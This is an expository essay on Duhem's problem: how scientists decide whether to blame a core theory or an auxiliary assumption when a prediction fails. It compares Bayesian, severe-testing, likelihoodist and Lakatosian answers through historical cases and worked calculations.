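A positive result is more probable if Newman is ill than if he is healthy, by a factor of about 500 with the Madison kit and 198 with the Middleton kit. The result is much weaker evidence about which kit it was. If Newman is ill, it very slightly favours Madison, and if he is healthy, it favours Middleton by 5 to 2. Sober uses no prior for T or A, and takes the example to refute the holist view that evidence against a pair of hypotheses must affect both in the same way.

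Suppose that only one person in 10,000 like Newman has tuberculosis and that the kit was equally likely to have come from either company. The positive result lowers the probability that Newman is healthy only from 0.9999 to 0.972, while it lowers the probability that the kit came from Madison from 0.5 to 0.29. The claim about the kit loses far more percentage points, but the odds that Newman is healthy fall by a much larger factor, 284. The likelihoods determine how strongly the test counts against Newman's health, but the doctor also needs the prior to know whether Newman is probably ill.

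Medical tests suit this method because the companies can measure how often their kits give wrong results. Sober doubts that there is an objective probability for the shape of Uranus's orbit if Newton's theory is false and there are only seven planets. Since r depends on that probability, it is often hardest to determine in the cases where it matters most.

### What protects a theory

Dietrich and Honenberger (2020), in *Duhem's problem revisited*, survey the philosophical approaches to the problem and agree with Duhem that logic alone does not solve it. They argue that assigning blame also requires epistemic information, meaning information about what there is reason to believe. On a Bayesian account, this information consists of priors and likelihoods, and either can protect a theory from blame.

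Geoffrey Hellman (1997), in *Bayes and Beyond*, used the Bayesian approach to explain the "protective belt", Lakatos's name for the auxiliaries that scientists give up before they touch a reasonably successful theory. He looked for conditions that would be sufficient to protect the theory. Comparing the two combinations in which only one of the hypotheses is true yields a simple condition of this sort. T will end up more probable than A if:

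- T had the higher prior, P(T) > P(A); and
- E is at least as probable if only T is true as it is if only A is true.

The first part concerns priors and the second concerns likelihoods. Independence isn't needed. The second part easily fits the case of the moon, because the tides could produce an acceleration of the right size and very few rivals to Newton's theory could predict one. It also fits a crucial experiment in which E is certain whichever hypothesis is false.

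Blame depends on the likelihoods as well as the priors. Prout's hypothesis had a prior of 0.9, and the accuracy of the chlorine measurements had a prior of 0.6. Suppose that, if Prout was right, a faulty measurement had only a 0.001 chance of yielding 35.83, rather than the 0.02 that Howson and Urbach used. If he was wrong, the chance would still be 0.01, whether the measurement was accurate or faulty. The probability of Prout's hypothesis would then have fallen to 0.26, and that of accurate measurements to 0.44. Prout's hypothesis would have ended lower despite its higher prior, because it could be true only if the figure came from a kind of error that almost never produces it.

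A higher prior is not necessary either, as the second scientist's case shows when r is 0.02. The condition is only sufficient, because a large advantage in one part can make up for a shortfall in the other.

This protection is also modest. In a crucial experiment with priors of 0.9 for T and 0.89 for A, both parts hold, but the probability of T falls to about 0.5. T keeps most of its standing only if r × o(A) is small, because Dorling's formula divides the odds on T by 1 + r × o(A). For those odds to fall by no more than a tenth, r has to be below 0.074 if A has a prior of 0.6, and below 0.012 if A has a prior of 0.9. These limits don't depend on the prior of T.

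### When a prior is said to explain resistance

Psychologists have taken up the claim that strong priors protect a theory. Gershman uses Strevens's formula to argue that people who keep a belief despite contrary evidence may be reasoning well. A high enough prior shifts the blame onto the auxiliary, so we do not need wishful thinking to explain why the belief survives.

The argument also relies on an assumption about likelihoods. Gershman explicitly assumes that people who give up an auxiliary put their confidence in replacements that make the evidence nearly certain. He cites findings that people tend to expect causes to be few and reliable. In an experiment by Laura Schulz and Jessica Sommerville, for example, four-year-olds who saw a cause produce its effect only some of the time inferred that something else was blocking it, rather than that it worked at random.

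This is evidence about one of the likelihoods, the probability of E if the core belief is true and the auxiliary false. It doesn't show how well people think rival beliefs would explain E, though the formula sets the probability of E under those rivals to 1 as well. This matters little for Gershman's purpose, because if people think the rivals explain E badly, r is below 1 and the core belief should survive even better than he calculates. But it would then survive partly because its rivals are weak, and a psychologist who measured only how strongly people held the belief would miss that.

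Evidence can affect a core hypothesis other than by refuting its combination with the auxiliary assumptions. The historical cases suggest that this happens more often than Gershman thinks. The moon's acceleration, the weight of chlorine and the turning iron rod all gave scientists further evidence about the core hypothesis, and in the case of the rod this outweighed the refutation.

Dorling also imagines the reverse, a successful prediction that discredits the theory behind it. Suppose a subject in a leading laboratory for extrasensory perception (ESP) guesses a thousand cards in a row correctly. T is the claims of ESP's defenders, including that such laboratories rule out cheating. A is the assumption that nobody cheated and that the psychological conditions were ideal. Together, T and A imply a perfect score. But the defenders say that conditions are almost never ideal, and if T is true,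 a perfect score would be close to impossible without ideal conditions. If T is false, cheating is a real possibility, and a cheat could easily get every card right.

The probability of T can fall even when the probability that T and A are both true rises. Suppose T has a prior of 1 in 2, the conditions are ideal one time in 1,000 if T is true, and cheating produces a perfect score one time in 20 if T is false. A perfect score then raises the probability that T and A are both true from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 51, but lowers the probability of T from 1 in 2 to 1 in 51. T should have become more probable according to Strevens's rule for results that change the probability of the pair without refuting it. The rule fails here because the score also bears on T in another way, by being much better evidence of cheating than of ESP.

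### When the priors do decide

Priors alone decide the blame when the surviving combinations make E about equally probable. One such case is a crucial experiment, where T's main rival predicted the result and r is therefore about 1. Two scientists who agree that these probabilities are about equal can trace all their disagreement about T and A to their priors, and better evidence about the likelihoods of E won't help them resolve it.

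The claim is also a good guide to T alone when the partial posterior of T is already high and no rival explains E better than T does without A. Under this condition, priors of 0.99 for Newton's theory and 0.8 for the absence of an unseen planet give Newton's theory a posterior of at least 0.95. An astronomer with those priors did not need to estimate how well other theories of gravity could explain Uranus's irregularities, as long as he was sure that none explained them better than an unseen planet would. With priors of 0.8 for both, the lower bound is 0.44, and he would have needed that estimate. If other theories without an unseen planet explained the irregularities only a fiftieth as well as an unseen planet did, Newton's theory would have had a posterior of 0.79.

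If r is small, T's survival does not depend on a high prior. Astronomers could treat the moon's acceleration as a minor problem for Newton's theory because it was also a problem for nearly all rival theories.

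## Does a consistent set of beliefs justify the blame?

Dorling's calculation shows that an astronomer who kept Newton's theory and gave up the assumption about tides could have been reasoning consistently. His critics reply that consistency is easy to achieve and poor evidence of where the mistake lies. Even r, the number that did most to keep Newton's theory probable, was Dorling's estimate of what a scientist of the time would have believed about rival theories.

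### The homework problem

Mayo (1997), in *Duhem's Problem, the Bayesian Way, and Error Statistics*, calls the Bayesian solution "Dorling's homework problem". The task is to take a case in which scientists blamed one hypothesis and spared another, and find probabilities that yield the same verdict. Mayo accepts that one can usually do this. But it only shows which hypothesis a person with those probabilities would blame, whereas Duhem asked which hypothesis is at fault.

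She makes the point by describing the lunar case without probabilities. If there is a great deal of evidence for T, hardly more evidence for A than against it, and nothing that could plausibly explain the result unless A is false, then the result indicates that A is false. The Bayesian version puts "the scientist believes that" in front of each of these conditions. It then follows that the scientist will believe A is false, but not that he has good reason to.

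Mayo is also right that someone with the reverse beliefs would blame Newton's theory just as consistently. But those beliefs include the likelihoods, which makes them harder to defend than she suggests. A scientist who held them would think the moon's acceleration was fifty times as probable if Newton's theory was false as it was if the theory was true and the tides were slowing the Earth. That would have been hard to defend for anyone who knew that most rival theories produced no lasting acceleration.

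Dorling tried to guard against choosing numbers to fit the answer. He says that the inputs should be best guesses about what scientists believed, made without prejudging whether the calculation will make them look rational, and that the main result should hold across the range of uncertainty in those guesses. The lunar case passes this check, since A takes most of the blame for every value of A's prior that Dorling thought plausible. This is a good defence of his account as history, but it doesn't show whether astronomers should have held those beliefs.

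*Beyond Bayesianism*, a reply to Hellman's *Bayes and Beyond* (1997), raises the related problem of explaining why scientists generally do well when they deflect blame from well-confirmed theories onto auxiliaries. A Bayesian explanation would need an objective basis for priors and a reason to expect that priors will usually have values that justify the practice. Dorling's result partly meets this need, because a small r justifies the practice for a wide range of priors. But a Bayesian must then explain why r should usually be small for well-confirmed theories. One reason is that any serious rival must match the theory's past successes as well as explain the anomaly, which Sober calls "a very tall order" in the case of Uranus.

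### Unknown rivals and known results

To estimate r, a scientist has to allow for theories that nobody has proposed, and Mayo doubts that anyone can do this. She also cites the philosopher Abner Shimony, who advised giving fairly low priors to the hypotheses under consideration to leave plenty of probability for the catch-all. Dorling gave the catch-all a probability of only 0.1.

Shimony's advice need not change the verdict. If Newton's theory starts at 0.3 and Dorling's other figures stay the same, T falls only to 0.294, while A falls from 0.6 to 0.02. But r might also change. Dorling could defend an r of 1/50 because physicists understood many of the rival theories well enough to say what they implied for the moon. If the catch-all has a probability of 0.7, and most of that belongs to theories nobody has described, it is much harder to say that so few of them would explain the acceleration.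 If r is 0.5, T falls from 0.3 to 0.20 and A falls only to 0.34, so A ends up more probable than T. A scientist who takes unknown theories seriously therefore has less basis for estimating r, even though his verdict depends more on that estimate.

Some Bayesians share this worry. Hartmann (2024), in *The Bayesian Research Programme in the Methodology of Science*, considers what should happen when someone proposes a theory that nobody expected. One suggestion is that the theory already had some probability as part of the catch-all. Hartmann finds this unsatisfactory, because the catch-all's probability does not determine the probability of any particular theory in it. Economists and philosophers have studied how people should revise their probabilities when they become aware of new possibilities, but he thinks this work has yet to be applied to changes of scientific theory.

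Hartmann does describe one kind of evidence about unknown rivals, scientists' failure to find an alternative after looking for one. With Richard Dawid and Jan Sprenger, he proved that under fairly weak conditions such a failure makes the existing theory more probable. Suppose a theory is equally likely to be the only one that fits the data or one of five that do. It is certainly true in the first case and has a one in five chance of being true in the second, so its probability is 0.6. If scientists would have had an even chance of finding an alternative in the second case, their failure raises the probability to 0.73. The gain depends on how likely they were to find an alternative if there was one, and the decades between the discovery of Mercury's anomaly and general relativity suggest that this chance can be small.

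The problem of old evidence, which later troubled Howson, also affects the likelihoods. Anyone who knows E gives it a probability of 1, so Bayesians have to ask what probability the scientist would have given it beforehand. In the moon example, Dorling asks what odds a typical non-Newtonian would have accepted on the correct figure before anyone had discovered the effect. Mayo says she has no idea how to set such odds, and she asks why they should matter to a scientist who knows the result and is trying to explain it.

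Worrall, in *Philosophy of Science*, points out that the advance of Mercury's perihelion, which astronomers had known about for decades, supported general relativity at least as strongly as the theory's successful prediction about starlight. He reports that no proposed solution to the problem of old evidence is widely accepted. Hartmann is less troubled and regards old evidence as a challenge for people building Bayesian models, like the unsolved problems that any scientific theory has.

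The difficulty is fairly mild in the moon example. Dorling's formulas need only the ratio r, and he estimated it from the equations of rival theories, which have the same implications whether or not anyone has observed the acceleration. The difficulty is worse for chlorine, because no theory told chemists how often a faulty measurement would yield 35.83. People can avoid the problem by writing down their likelihoods before the result arrives.

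### Testing the auxiliary separately

Mayo instead uses probabilities to describe how reliable a test is and gives none to the hypotheses. A hypothesis passes a severe test if the result fits it and if the test would very probably have produced a worse fit had the hypothesis been false. Duhem had compared the physicist to a doctor, who cannot take the patient apart. Mayo accepts the comparison but draws the opposite conclusion, because a doctor can test for strep throat without listing every other cause of a sore throat or giving each one a probability.

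Her main illustration is a study that compares lung cancer rates in people exposed to a substance and people who were not. Suppose the exposed group has more cancer, and an excess that large would appear only 1% of the time if the substance were harmless. The claim that the substance increases the risk has then passed a severe test. Suppose instead that the rates are equal. A researcher who is sure the substance is dangerous might search the data, find that the exposed group took more vitamins, and conclude that the vitamins hid the harm. Or he might notice that high cholesterol is more common in the exposed group and report that as the harm.

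Both explanations fit the data, but neither has passed a severe test, because the researcher had many chances to find a difference. If he checked twenty unrelated factors, each with a 1% chance of differing this much by luck, he had an 18% chance of finding at least one that did. Mayo thinks many rescues of a core hypothesis go wrong in this way, because someone chose the new auxiliary to fit the result.

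She would therefore not accept an excuse until it has passed a severe test of its own. Scientists can sometimes show that an excuse is wrong, for example by creating conditions in which the supposed disturbance should appear and finding that it is absent or too small to explain the failed prediction. To blame an auxiliary, they need positive evidence that it failed. If they can neither establish the excuse nor rule it out, they should leave the question open.

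In her earlier discussion of the moon, Mayo says Dorling confused having evidence against A with lacking evidence for it. Astronomers had no strong evidence that tidal friction was negligible, which is a good reason for not blaming Newton. But the unexplained acceleration did not show that tides were responsible, and in her view, assigning A a probability of 0.003 treats it as if it did. She thinks scientists who reasoned like this would too easily blame true auxiliaries.

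How often scientists blame A wrongly depends on how accurate their probabilities are. If hypotheses to which they give a probability of 0.003 turn out to be true three times in a thousand, they will rarely blame A wrongly. Consistency alone doesn't limit how often they are wrong. This is the strongest part of Mayo's case, because scientists need accuracy as well as consistency, and Bayes' rule guarantees only consistency.

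Severe tests can be part of Bayesian reasoning rather than an alternative to it. A Bayesian can describe a severe test as one that the hypothesis will probably pass if it is true and very probably fail if it is false. Passing multiplies the odds on the hypothesis by a large factor. If the hypothesis being tested is the auxiliary, the result changes P(A), and the new value then goes into Dorling's formulas.

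Mayo would still object that the formulas let confidence in T affect how much A is blamed. She argues that an experiment is supposed to inform scientists about their hypotheses, so interpreting it in the light of their earlier opinions would bias the result. She also notes that Dorling treats T and A as independent. But they are independent only until E is known. After that, strong evidence for T is also evidence against A, so a scientist who ignored it would lose information about A.

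Mayo's approach also has a catch-all problem. To know that a hypothesis would probably have done worse on a test if it were false, one needs some idea of what the test would have shown in that case. This is easy for a throat infection but much harder for a claim such as "nothing else interfered", which can be false in ways nobody has imagined. Mayo proposes testing for particular errors one at a time, but ruling out every interference anyone has suggested doesn't rule out those nobody has thought of.

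### Attempts to save Newton after the 1919 eclipse

Mayo's main historical example is the 1919 eclipse, when Arthur Eddington and others measured how much starlight bends as it passes the Sun. General relativity predicted twice the deflection that Newton's law implies if light has mass. In Mayo's account, even staunch Newtonians soon accepted that the larger deflection was real, but they did not immediately give up Newton's law. At a meeting about the results, Ludwik Silberstein pointed to a portrait of Newton and said they owed it to him to proceed carefully.

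Here T is Newton's law and A is the assumption that only the Sun's gravity had bent the light. For about three years, scientists proposed other causes, including the Sun's corona and the ether, the medium in which light waves were supposed to travel. Anderson suggested that the moon's shadow had cooled the air, which then acted as a lens. His critics replied that this would have required a large drop in temperature that nobody had observed. They also calculated that the effect would be negligible even under different conditions. Critics likewise objected that the other proposed causes were too weak to explain the deflection, and that causes strong enough to explain it would have had other effects that did not occur.

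Supporters of Einstein also had to explain an awkward result. One set of photographs, taken at Sobral in Brazil, agreed with the Newtonian value. Eddington blamed the instrument, because the Sun's heat had distorted a mirror and changed the focus. The observers had recorded "a serious change of focus" when they developed the plates. To use the photographs, astronomers needed to know the change in scale between the eclipse plates and the comparison plates to within 0.03 millimetres, and they did not.

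Mayo argues against the suspicion that the astronomers were discarding inconvenient data: Newtonians had every reason to object and would have done so if they had found any grounds. Scientists could judge the argument about the mirror without agreeing on a theory of gravity. The episode is good evidence for her claim that scientists can often test an auxiliary separately, though this account of the history is her own.

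Mayo uses the physicist Oliver Lodge to show what is wrong with relying on personal beliefs. Lodge was a spiritualist who thought the ether allowed him to communicate with his dead son, so he was deeply attached to a Newtonian picture of the world. Mayo argues that the Bayesian approach would have entitled him to be practically certain that something other than gravity had bent the light.

That would have taken more extreme beliefs than she implies, because Einstein had predicted the result. Suppose Lodge gave A a probability of 0.6 and thought that another cause would produce a deflection of the observed size one time in 20. Suppose he also gave general relativity half of the probability he left for Newton's law being wrong, and thought that no other rival could explain the result without another cause. Then r is 0.5/0.05 = 10. An initial probability of 0.9 for Newton's law would fall to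 0.36, while the probability of A would stay at 0.6.

To be nearly certain that A was false, he would have to start with a probability of about 0.999 for Newton's law. The table shows how he should then respond as critics rule out other causes, assuming their tests exclude the same share of these causes whether or not Newton was right.

| Share of other causes ruled out, by probability | Newton's law | A |
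|---|---|---|
| None | 0.984 | 0.015 |
| 90% | 0.87 | 0.13 |
| 99% | 0.40 | 0.60 |

Here, the tests that Mayo describes raise the odds on A from 1.5 to 15 and then to 150. So a Bayesian can explain why it mattered that critics ruled out the shadow and the corona as causes, and even a very committed Newtonian should eventually have changed his mind. But if Lodge had started with a probability of 0.99999 for Newton's law, he would still have ended at 0.985. A personalist cannot call that prior wrong, whereas Mayo can object that Lodge had no good evidence for any of the other causes, however strongly he believed in one.

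Mayo also argues that the Newtonians did not regard the deflection as strong evidence of another cause, since they worked so hard to find independent support for particular causes. This argument is less convincing, because someone can be sure that some cause exists without knowing which, as Le Verrier was when he set out to explain the orbit of Uranus.

### Priors without an objective basis

Worrall makes the complaint about stubborn priors with a more extreme example. A creationist knows all the evidence from fossils and dating methods, and has updated on it correctly. She still gives a probability of 0.999999 to the view that God created the Earth in 4004 BC and one in a million to Darwin's theory. This is possible if her priors were extreme enough, and personalists do not forbid such priors. If the evidence favours Darwin by a billion to one, for example, she must have begun with odds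 of about 10^15 to 1 in favour of creation.

Bayesians can prove that, in certain circumstances, people with very different priors will agree in the long run. Worrall answers that the creationist is unreasonable now, and that a satisfactory account of science has to imply this. He concludes that personalism captures at best part of scientific rationality and needs restrictions on priors, but he admits it is unclear how a Bayesian could justify them.

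John Earman, who wrote *Bayes or Bust?*, is more sympathetic. Mayo quotes him as calling Dorling's proposal a "highly qualified success for Bayesianism" and an illuminating way to represent the problem, though he agrees with her that it does not solve the problem. Sober cites Earman when making the simplest form of the objection, that subjective probabilities provide no reason why one hypothesis *should* take more of the blame than another.

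Howson replied that people who run a test really want to know how probable the hypothesis is, which requires a prior. Mayo (1997), in *Response to Howson and Laudan*, answers with a version of one of Howson's own examples. Mary takes a college admissions test. Students who are ready for college always pass, and so do 5% of those who are not ready. Mary comes from a population in which only one student in a thousand is ready. She passes, but the probability that she is not ready is still 98%. If half the students in her population were ready, that probability would be about 5%.

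Mayo objects that, whatever Mary scored, Howson's calculation would have put the probability that she was ready below one half, because of the other students in her population. The calculation is correct for someone who has to bet on whether Mary is ready and knows nothing else about her. But her score is still evidence of readiness, since it multiplies the odds that she is ready by 20 whichever population she comes from. That factor is the likelihood ratio, and Mayo is right that the posterior alone doesn't show it.

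### Sober's answer without priors

In *Likelihood, Model Selection, and the Duhem-Quine Problem*, Elliott Sober tries to answer Duhem's question using likelihoods alone. He opposes holism, which comes in two forms. Nondistributive holists hold that evidence counts for or against only the whole combination of T and A. Distributive holists accept that evidence also counts for or against each member, but hold that it must affect T and A in the same way.

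His tuberculosis example, in which a patient called Newman tests positive with a kit from either Madison or Middleton, is a counterexample to both. The result was much stronger evidence about Newman's health than about which company made the kit. Each company had measured its kit's error rates on 1,000 people with tuberculosis and 1,000 without, so the rates don't depend on anyone's opinion. But the result is evidence for one company if Newman is ill and for the other if he isn't, so someone who can't say how likely he is to be ill learns nothing about who made the kit.

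In practice, doctors know which kit they are using but are less sure of its exact error rates. Sober therefore asks whether Newman's result should change the estimates for the Madison kit. If the result is correct, the kit has now detected 998 of 1,001 cases instead of 997 of 1,000. If it is a false alarm, the kit has now given 3 false positives in 1,001 healthy people instead of 2 in 1,000. The result still favours illness by more than 300 to 1, but it favours the revised estimates over the old ones by at most about 3 to 2, because one more patient barely changes estimates based on 2,000.

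Galileo was in a similar position when he saw moons around Jupiter. He had already checked his telescope by reading inscriptions on distant buildings and identifying the flags of approaching ships. His observations were therefore strong evidence about Jupiter and little evidence about the telescope. He did not need a prior probability that Jupiter has moons. Sober admits that people could reasonably have wondered whether a telescope that worked on Earth would also work on the sky. Still, Sober and Mayo agree that scientists can often escape Duhem's problem by measuring an instrument's reliability on cases where they can check the answer before using it on one where they can't.

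Sober's method does not work when a hypothesis leaves open how probable the result is. "Newton's theory is false" covers many theories, and its likelihood is an average of theirs, weighted by how probable each would be if Newton were wrong. Those weights are again subjective probabilities. Dorling's 2% is such a weight, so likelihoods alone cannot supply it.

For hypotheses with adjustable parameters, such as the claim that some straight line relates two quantities, Sober uses the Akaike information criterion. It estimates how well a model will predict new data, based on the model's fit to existing data and a penalty for each adjustable parameter. Biologists can use it to compare possible family trees of humans, chimpanzees and gorillas, each combined with different assumptions about how DNA changes. The data may favour one tree under all the assumptions without clearly favouring any one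 assumption. However, the comparison covers only the combinations that somebody has specified.

Scientists often write down alternatives to only one of the hypotheses. Adams and Le Verrier looked for another planet and did not construct a rival to Newton's theory, so they had no rival theory's likelihood to compare with that of Newton's. Sober does not think philosophers have to tell scientists which hypothesis to replace. The anomalies themselves did not show that a new planet would explain Uranus's orbit and a new theory would explain Mercury's.

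Likelihoods also give no reason to prefer one explanation over another when both make the result equally probable. Sober borrows Hans Reichenbach's example of a triangle whose measured angles add up to more than 180 degrees. Either space is curved, or space is flat and some universal force distorts the measurements. After the eclipse, a Newtonian could have created the same kind of tie by proposing a cause that bent light by exactly the amount Einstein predicted. A Bayesian would break the tie with priors, and Mayo would ask whether that cause had passed a severe test.

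### What remains in dispute

The philosopher Larry Laudan (1997) argues that scientists care less about whether a theory is true or probable than about how well it solves empirical problems, and that both sides have neglected this. He warned Mayo that she risked solving a different problem from Duhem's. Mayo replied that Laudan himself had changed the question. He had once suggested spreading the blame evenly over all the hypotheses and then comparing whole systems of theories, which in her view gives up on finding the mistake.

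Hartmann defends Bayesianism as a progressive research programme, but mainly because it helps with new questions about scientific method. He doubts that Dorling's solution to Duhem's problem would have impressed Lakatos. In *Duhem's problem revisited*, Dietrich and Honenberger propose judging solutions by how well they use the different kinds of information that bear on where the fault lies.

One of their examples, from the philosopher Lindley Darden, shows how such information can help. In 1905 Lucien Cuénot reported that crossing yellow mice with each other gave about 2.55 yellow offspring to every 1 of another color, but Mendel's theory predicted 3 to 1. He also could not breed any mice that had inherited the yellow factor from both parents. Cuénot suggested that eggs and sperm carrying the yellow factor did not combine with each other. W. E. Castle and C. C. Little instead blamed an unstated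 assumption, that all embryos are equally likely to survive. They proposed that embryos with two yellow factors died, and the smaller number of young in Cuénot's crosses supported this proposal.

A Bayesian and Mayo could both accept this as a good reason to blame the assumption about survival, because the number of young is evidence about the embryos that is separate from the colour ratio. When a prediction has failed and nobody has such evidence yet, Mayo would decline to assign blame, whereas a Bayesian would say how probable each hypothesis is. Those probabilities are useful to someone who has to act before better evidence arrives, but they are only as good as the priors and likelihoods used to calculate them.

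## How many failed predictions can a core hypothesis survive?

The calculations so far cover only one or two results. A hypothesis that people care about usually fails more often than that, and each time its defenders can blame something else. The philosopher Imre Lakatos gave the best-known account of how long they can reasonably keep doing this. He thought failed predictions were so common in science that merely counting them was pointless.

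### Lakatos's research programmes

Lakatos (1978), in *The methodology of scientific research programmes*, judges whole research programmes rather than single hypotheses. A programme has a hard core, which its members agree not to blame when a prediction fails, and a protective belt of auxiliary hypotheses, which they change instead. It also has methods for deciding what to change. The hard core of Newton's programme was the three laws of motion and the law of gravitation. If a planet strays from its predicted path, a Newtonian checks his assumptions about how the atmosphere bends light, and he may end up proposing an unseen planet.

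On this account every programme has unsolved anomalies at every stage. When Newton published his theory, it was common knowledge that it could not properly explain the motion of the moon. A programme is judged instead by the results of changes to its belt. In a progressive programme, each new version predicts something that neither the earlier versions nor the rivals predicted, and some of these predictions come true. In a degenerating programme, the changes only accommodate known facts, or the new predictions keep failing.

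As an example of progress, Lakatos cites Edmond Halley, who used Newton's theory and a short stretch of a comet's path to calculate when and where the comet would return. It came back on schedule, after Newton and Halley had died. His example of degeneration is Marxism, and he lists four failed predictions: that workers would become absolutely poorer, that the first socialist revolution would happen in the most industrialised society, that socialist societies would have no revolutions, and that socialist countries would have no conflicts of interest. Marxists explained each failure only after it happened.

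This leads to an answer to Duhem's problem that is quite unlike the Bayesian one. Lakatos (1968), in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, recommends replacing first one of the conflicting theories, then the other, then possibly both, and keeping whichever version brings the biggest gain in successful new predictions. So scientists find out where the fault lay by seeing which repair worked. This took very little time for Uranus but more than half a century for Mercury.

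Lakatos sets no deadline for abandoning a research programme. He says a programme may need decades to get going, and that sticking to a degenerating one is not dishonest as long as its record is kept public. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* adds that, on his view, a programme can lose its scientific standing and later recover it, so a verdict is seldom final. This is reasonable advice about what to work on. A scientist might sensibly spend years on a hypothesis with a probability of 0.1 if it would be important if true and few others were pursuing it. But the advice is much less help in deciding how strongly to believe the hypothesis today.

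Lakatos would have refused to put a number on that. He accepted Popper's argument that every scientific theory has a probability of zero whatever the evidence, and Hartmann quotes him as saying that probabilism, as a theory of knowledge, had been "degenerating for a long time". Dorling's formulas would be useless if T had a prior of zero. But Popper's argument is about laws that are supposed to hold everywhere and always. Dorling's T was much narrower, so its prior can be above zero.

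### A new excuse for every failure

Suppose that T starts at 0.9 and that its holders derive a series of predictions from it. Each prediction needs a new auxiliary with a probability of 0.6, independent of T and of the other auxiliaries, and each prediction fails. One failure divides the odds on T by 1 + r × o(A), where r measures how well T's rivals explain the failure without the help of a false auxiliary. If r stays the same throughout, n failures divide the odds n times:

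odds on T after n failures = o(T) / (1 + r × o(A))^n

The odds on each auxiliary are 1.5, so the divisor is 1.03 if r is 0.02 and 2.5 if r is 1.

| Failures | T if r = 0.02 | T if r = 0.2 | T if r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.897 | 0.874 | 0.783 |
| 3 | 0.892 | 0.804 | 0.365 |
| 5 | 0.886 | 0.708 | 0.084 |
| 10 | 0.870 | 0.395 | 0.001 |

In the last column, T can be true after five failures only if all five auxiliaries were false, which had a probability of about 1 in 100 beforehand. The rivals explain the failures whether or not the auxiliaries were true.

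A higher prior lets T survive surprisingly few extra failures. With r at 1, T falls below one half at the third failure if it starts at 0.9, at the sixth if it starts at 0.99, and at the eighth if it starts at 0.999. The probability of the auxiliaries matters more. A single failure with an auxiliary at 0.99 divides the odds on T by 100, slightly more than five failures with auxiliaries at 0.6 do together.

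The table also assumes that the defender's confidence in each new auxiliary stays the same however many he has already blamed. After blaming five in a row, he ought to trust the sixth less. Suppose he treats his initial confidence of 0.6 as a record of five earlier auxiliaries, three of which held up, and adds each one he blames to that record as a failure. If T is true, his confidence in the next auxiliary falls from 3/5 to 3/6, then 3/7, and reaches 3/10 after five failures. With r = 1, the probability of T is then 0.30 instead of 0.084. But by his own figures, the next prediction now has a 70% chance of resting on a false assumption. He has kept more of his confidence in T by admitting that he cannot reliably predict anything from it, which is roughly what Lakatos meant by degeneration.

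Keeping a record of this kind does not require Bayesian probabilities. In *Corroboration and auxiliary hypotheses*, Rowbottom (2010) argues that followers of Popper can measure how well each auxiliary has stood up to tests and use this to guide what they do. He also argues that their approach is as good as the Bayesian one in this respect.

### When one rival predicts every failure

In the first column of the table, T appears to survive repeated failures easily, but this depends on r staying at 0.02. An r of 0.02 means that 2% of the probability left for rivals belongs to theories that explain the failure. Keeping r at 0.02 for ten failures assumes that each failure is explained by a different set of rivals with 2% of that probability.

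Suppose instead that a single rival explains all ten failures. Its prior is 2% of 0.1, or 0.002, so T starts 450 times as probable. The failures are as improbable under the other rivals as under T. The first failure has exactly the effect shown in the table, but each failure also divides the ratio of T's probability to this rival's by 2.5.

| Failures | T | The rival that explains them all |
|---|---|---|
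| 1 | 0.897 | 0.005 |
| 3 | 0.874 | 0.030 |
| 5 | 0.754 | 0.164 |
| 7 | 0.406 | 0.550 |
| 10 | 0.045 | 0.950 |

The first few failures barely change the probability of T. But they increase the successful rival's share of the probability that T is false, and r grows with that share, from 0.02 at the first failure to 0.67 at the sixth. Someone who kept using the initial value of r would therefore be badly wrong by the end. After ten failures, the probability of T is 0.87 if the failures have nothing in common except that T got them wrong, but 0.045 if one rival theory predicted all ten results correctly.

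This explains much of Lakatos's rule that there must be "no elimination without the acceptance of a better theory". In his view, even if Mercury's orbit refuted Newton's theory, only Einstein's theory made people reject it. As a rule about belief, this is too strong. Confidence in T can collapse without a worked-out rival, as long as the failures would have been unsurprising if T were false. If the four Marxist predictions had each depended on an auxiliary with probability 0.6, and r had been 1 each time, their failure would have lowered a prior of 0.9 to 0.19 without any rival theory of where capitalism was heading. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that Lakatos himself allowed exceptions, since he seems to have thought that people could reasonably give up Marxism without a replacement.

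The arithmetic supports Lakatos more fully on successes. He says that a few stunning predictions can tilt the balance, while trivial ones count for nothing however many there are. A success that is 100 times as probable if T is true as if T is false multiplies the odds on T by 100, enough to offset five failures in the last column of the first table. A dropped stone's fall to the ground is equally probable on every serious theory, so even a million repetitions don't change the odds. The return of Halley's comet counts both for Lakatos, who emphasizes whether the predicted fact was new, and for the Bayesian, who emphasizes how improbable it was without T.

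### The same excuse every time

Defenders of T may also blame one auxiliary repeatedly. With the same priors and r at 1, the first failure lowers the probability of T from 0.9 to 0.783. If a false A makes further failures as likely as the rivals do, every possibility that survived the first failure predicts the later ones equally well, so the probability of T stays at 0.783 however many follow.

Copernicus's followers faced repeated failures of one prediction. If the Earth goes round the Sun, the nearest stars should shift slightly against the more distant ones during the year. Astronomers did not detect such a shift until 1838, nearly three centuries after Copernicus published. His followers could say each time that the stars were too far away for the shift to be visible, and they were right. The later failures counted only slightly against their hypothesis, since a shift too small for one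 telescope would probably be too small for a slightly better one. They did count against it, because each improvement in the instruments meant that the stars had to be even further away.

An excuse of this kind also prevents T from gaining support from later successes on the same test, because T no longer predicts them. Suppose that success is certain if T and A are both true, and a coin toss otherwise. Before the first failure, a success would have raised the odds on T from 9:1 to 14.4:1. After it, a success would leave the probability of T at 0.783, because the failure has ruled out T and A both being true.

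Blaming A protects T from repeated failures only if A's falsity predicts them. If a false A gives each failure an even chance, and a rival combined with A makes each one certain, the probability of T falls to 0.69 after the first failure, 0.41 after the third and 0.16 after the fifth. "Something must have gone wrong with the test" is often this weaker kind of excuse, because a faulty test can also give the expected result.

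### When people protect a belief

Gershman argues that protecting a belief is rational if it has a high prior compared with the auxiliary, and if whatever replaces the auxiliary makes the surprising result nearly certain. People who expect causes to be few and reliable tend to meet the second condition. They may not know in advance which explanations matter, but after a surprising result they shift nearly all the probability to those that predicted it. As evidence that people favour narrow hypotheses, Gershman cites an experiment in which Perfors and Navarro asked people to invent concepts that apply to some of the numbers from 1 to 1,000, such as "prime". Of these concepts, 83% covered a fifth of the numbers or fewer. Gershman acknowledges that people may prefer narrow concepts simply because they are easier to think of.

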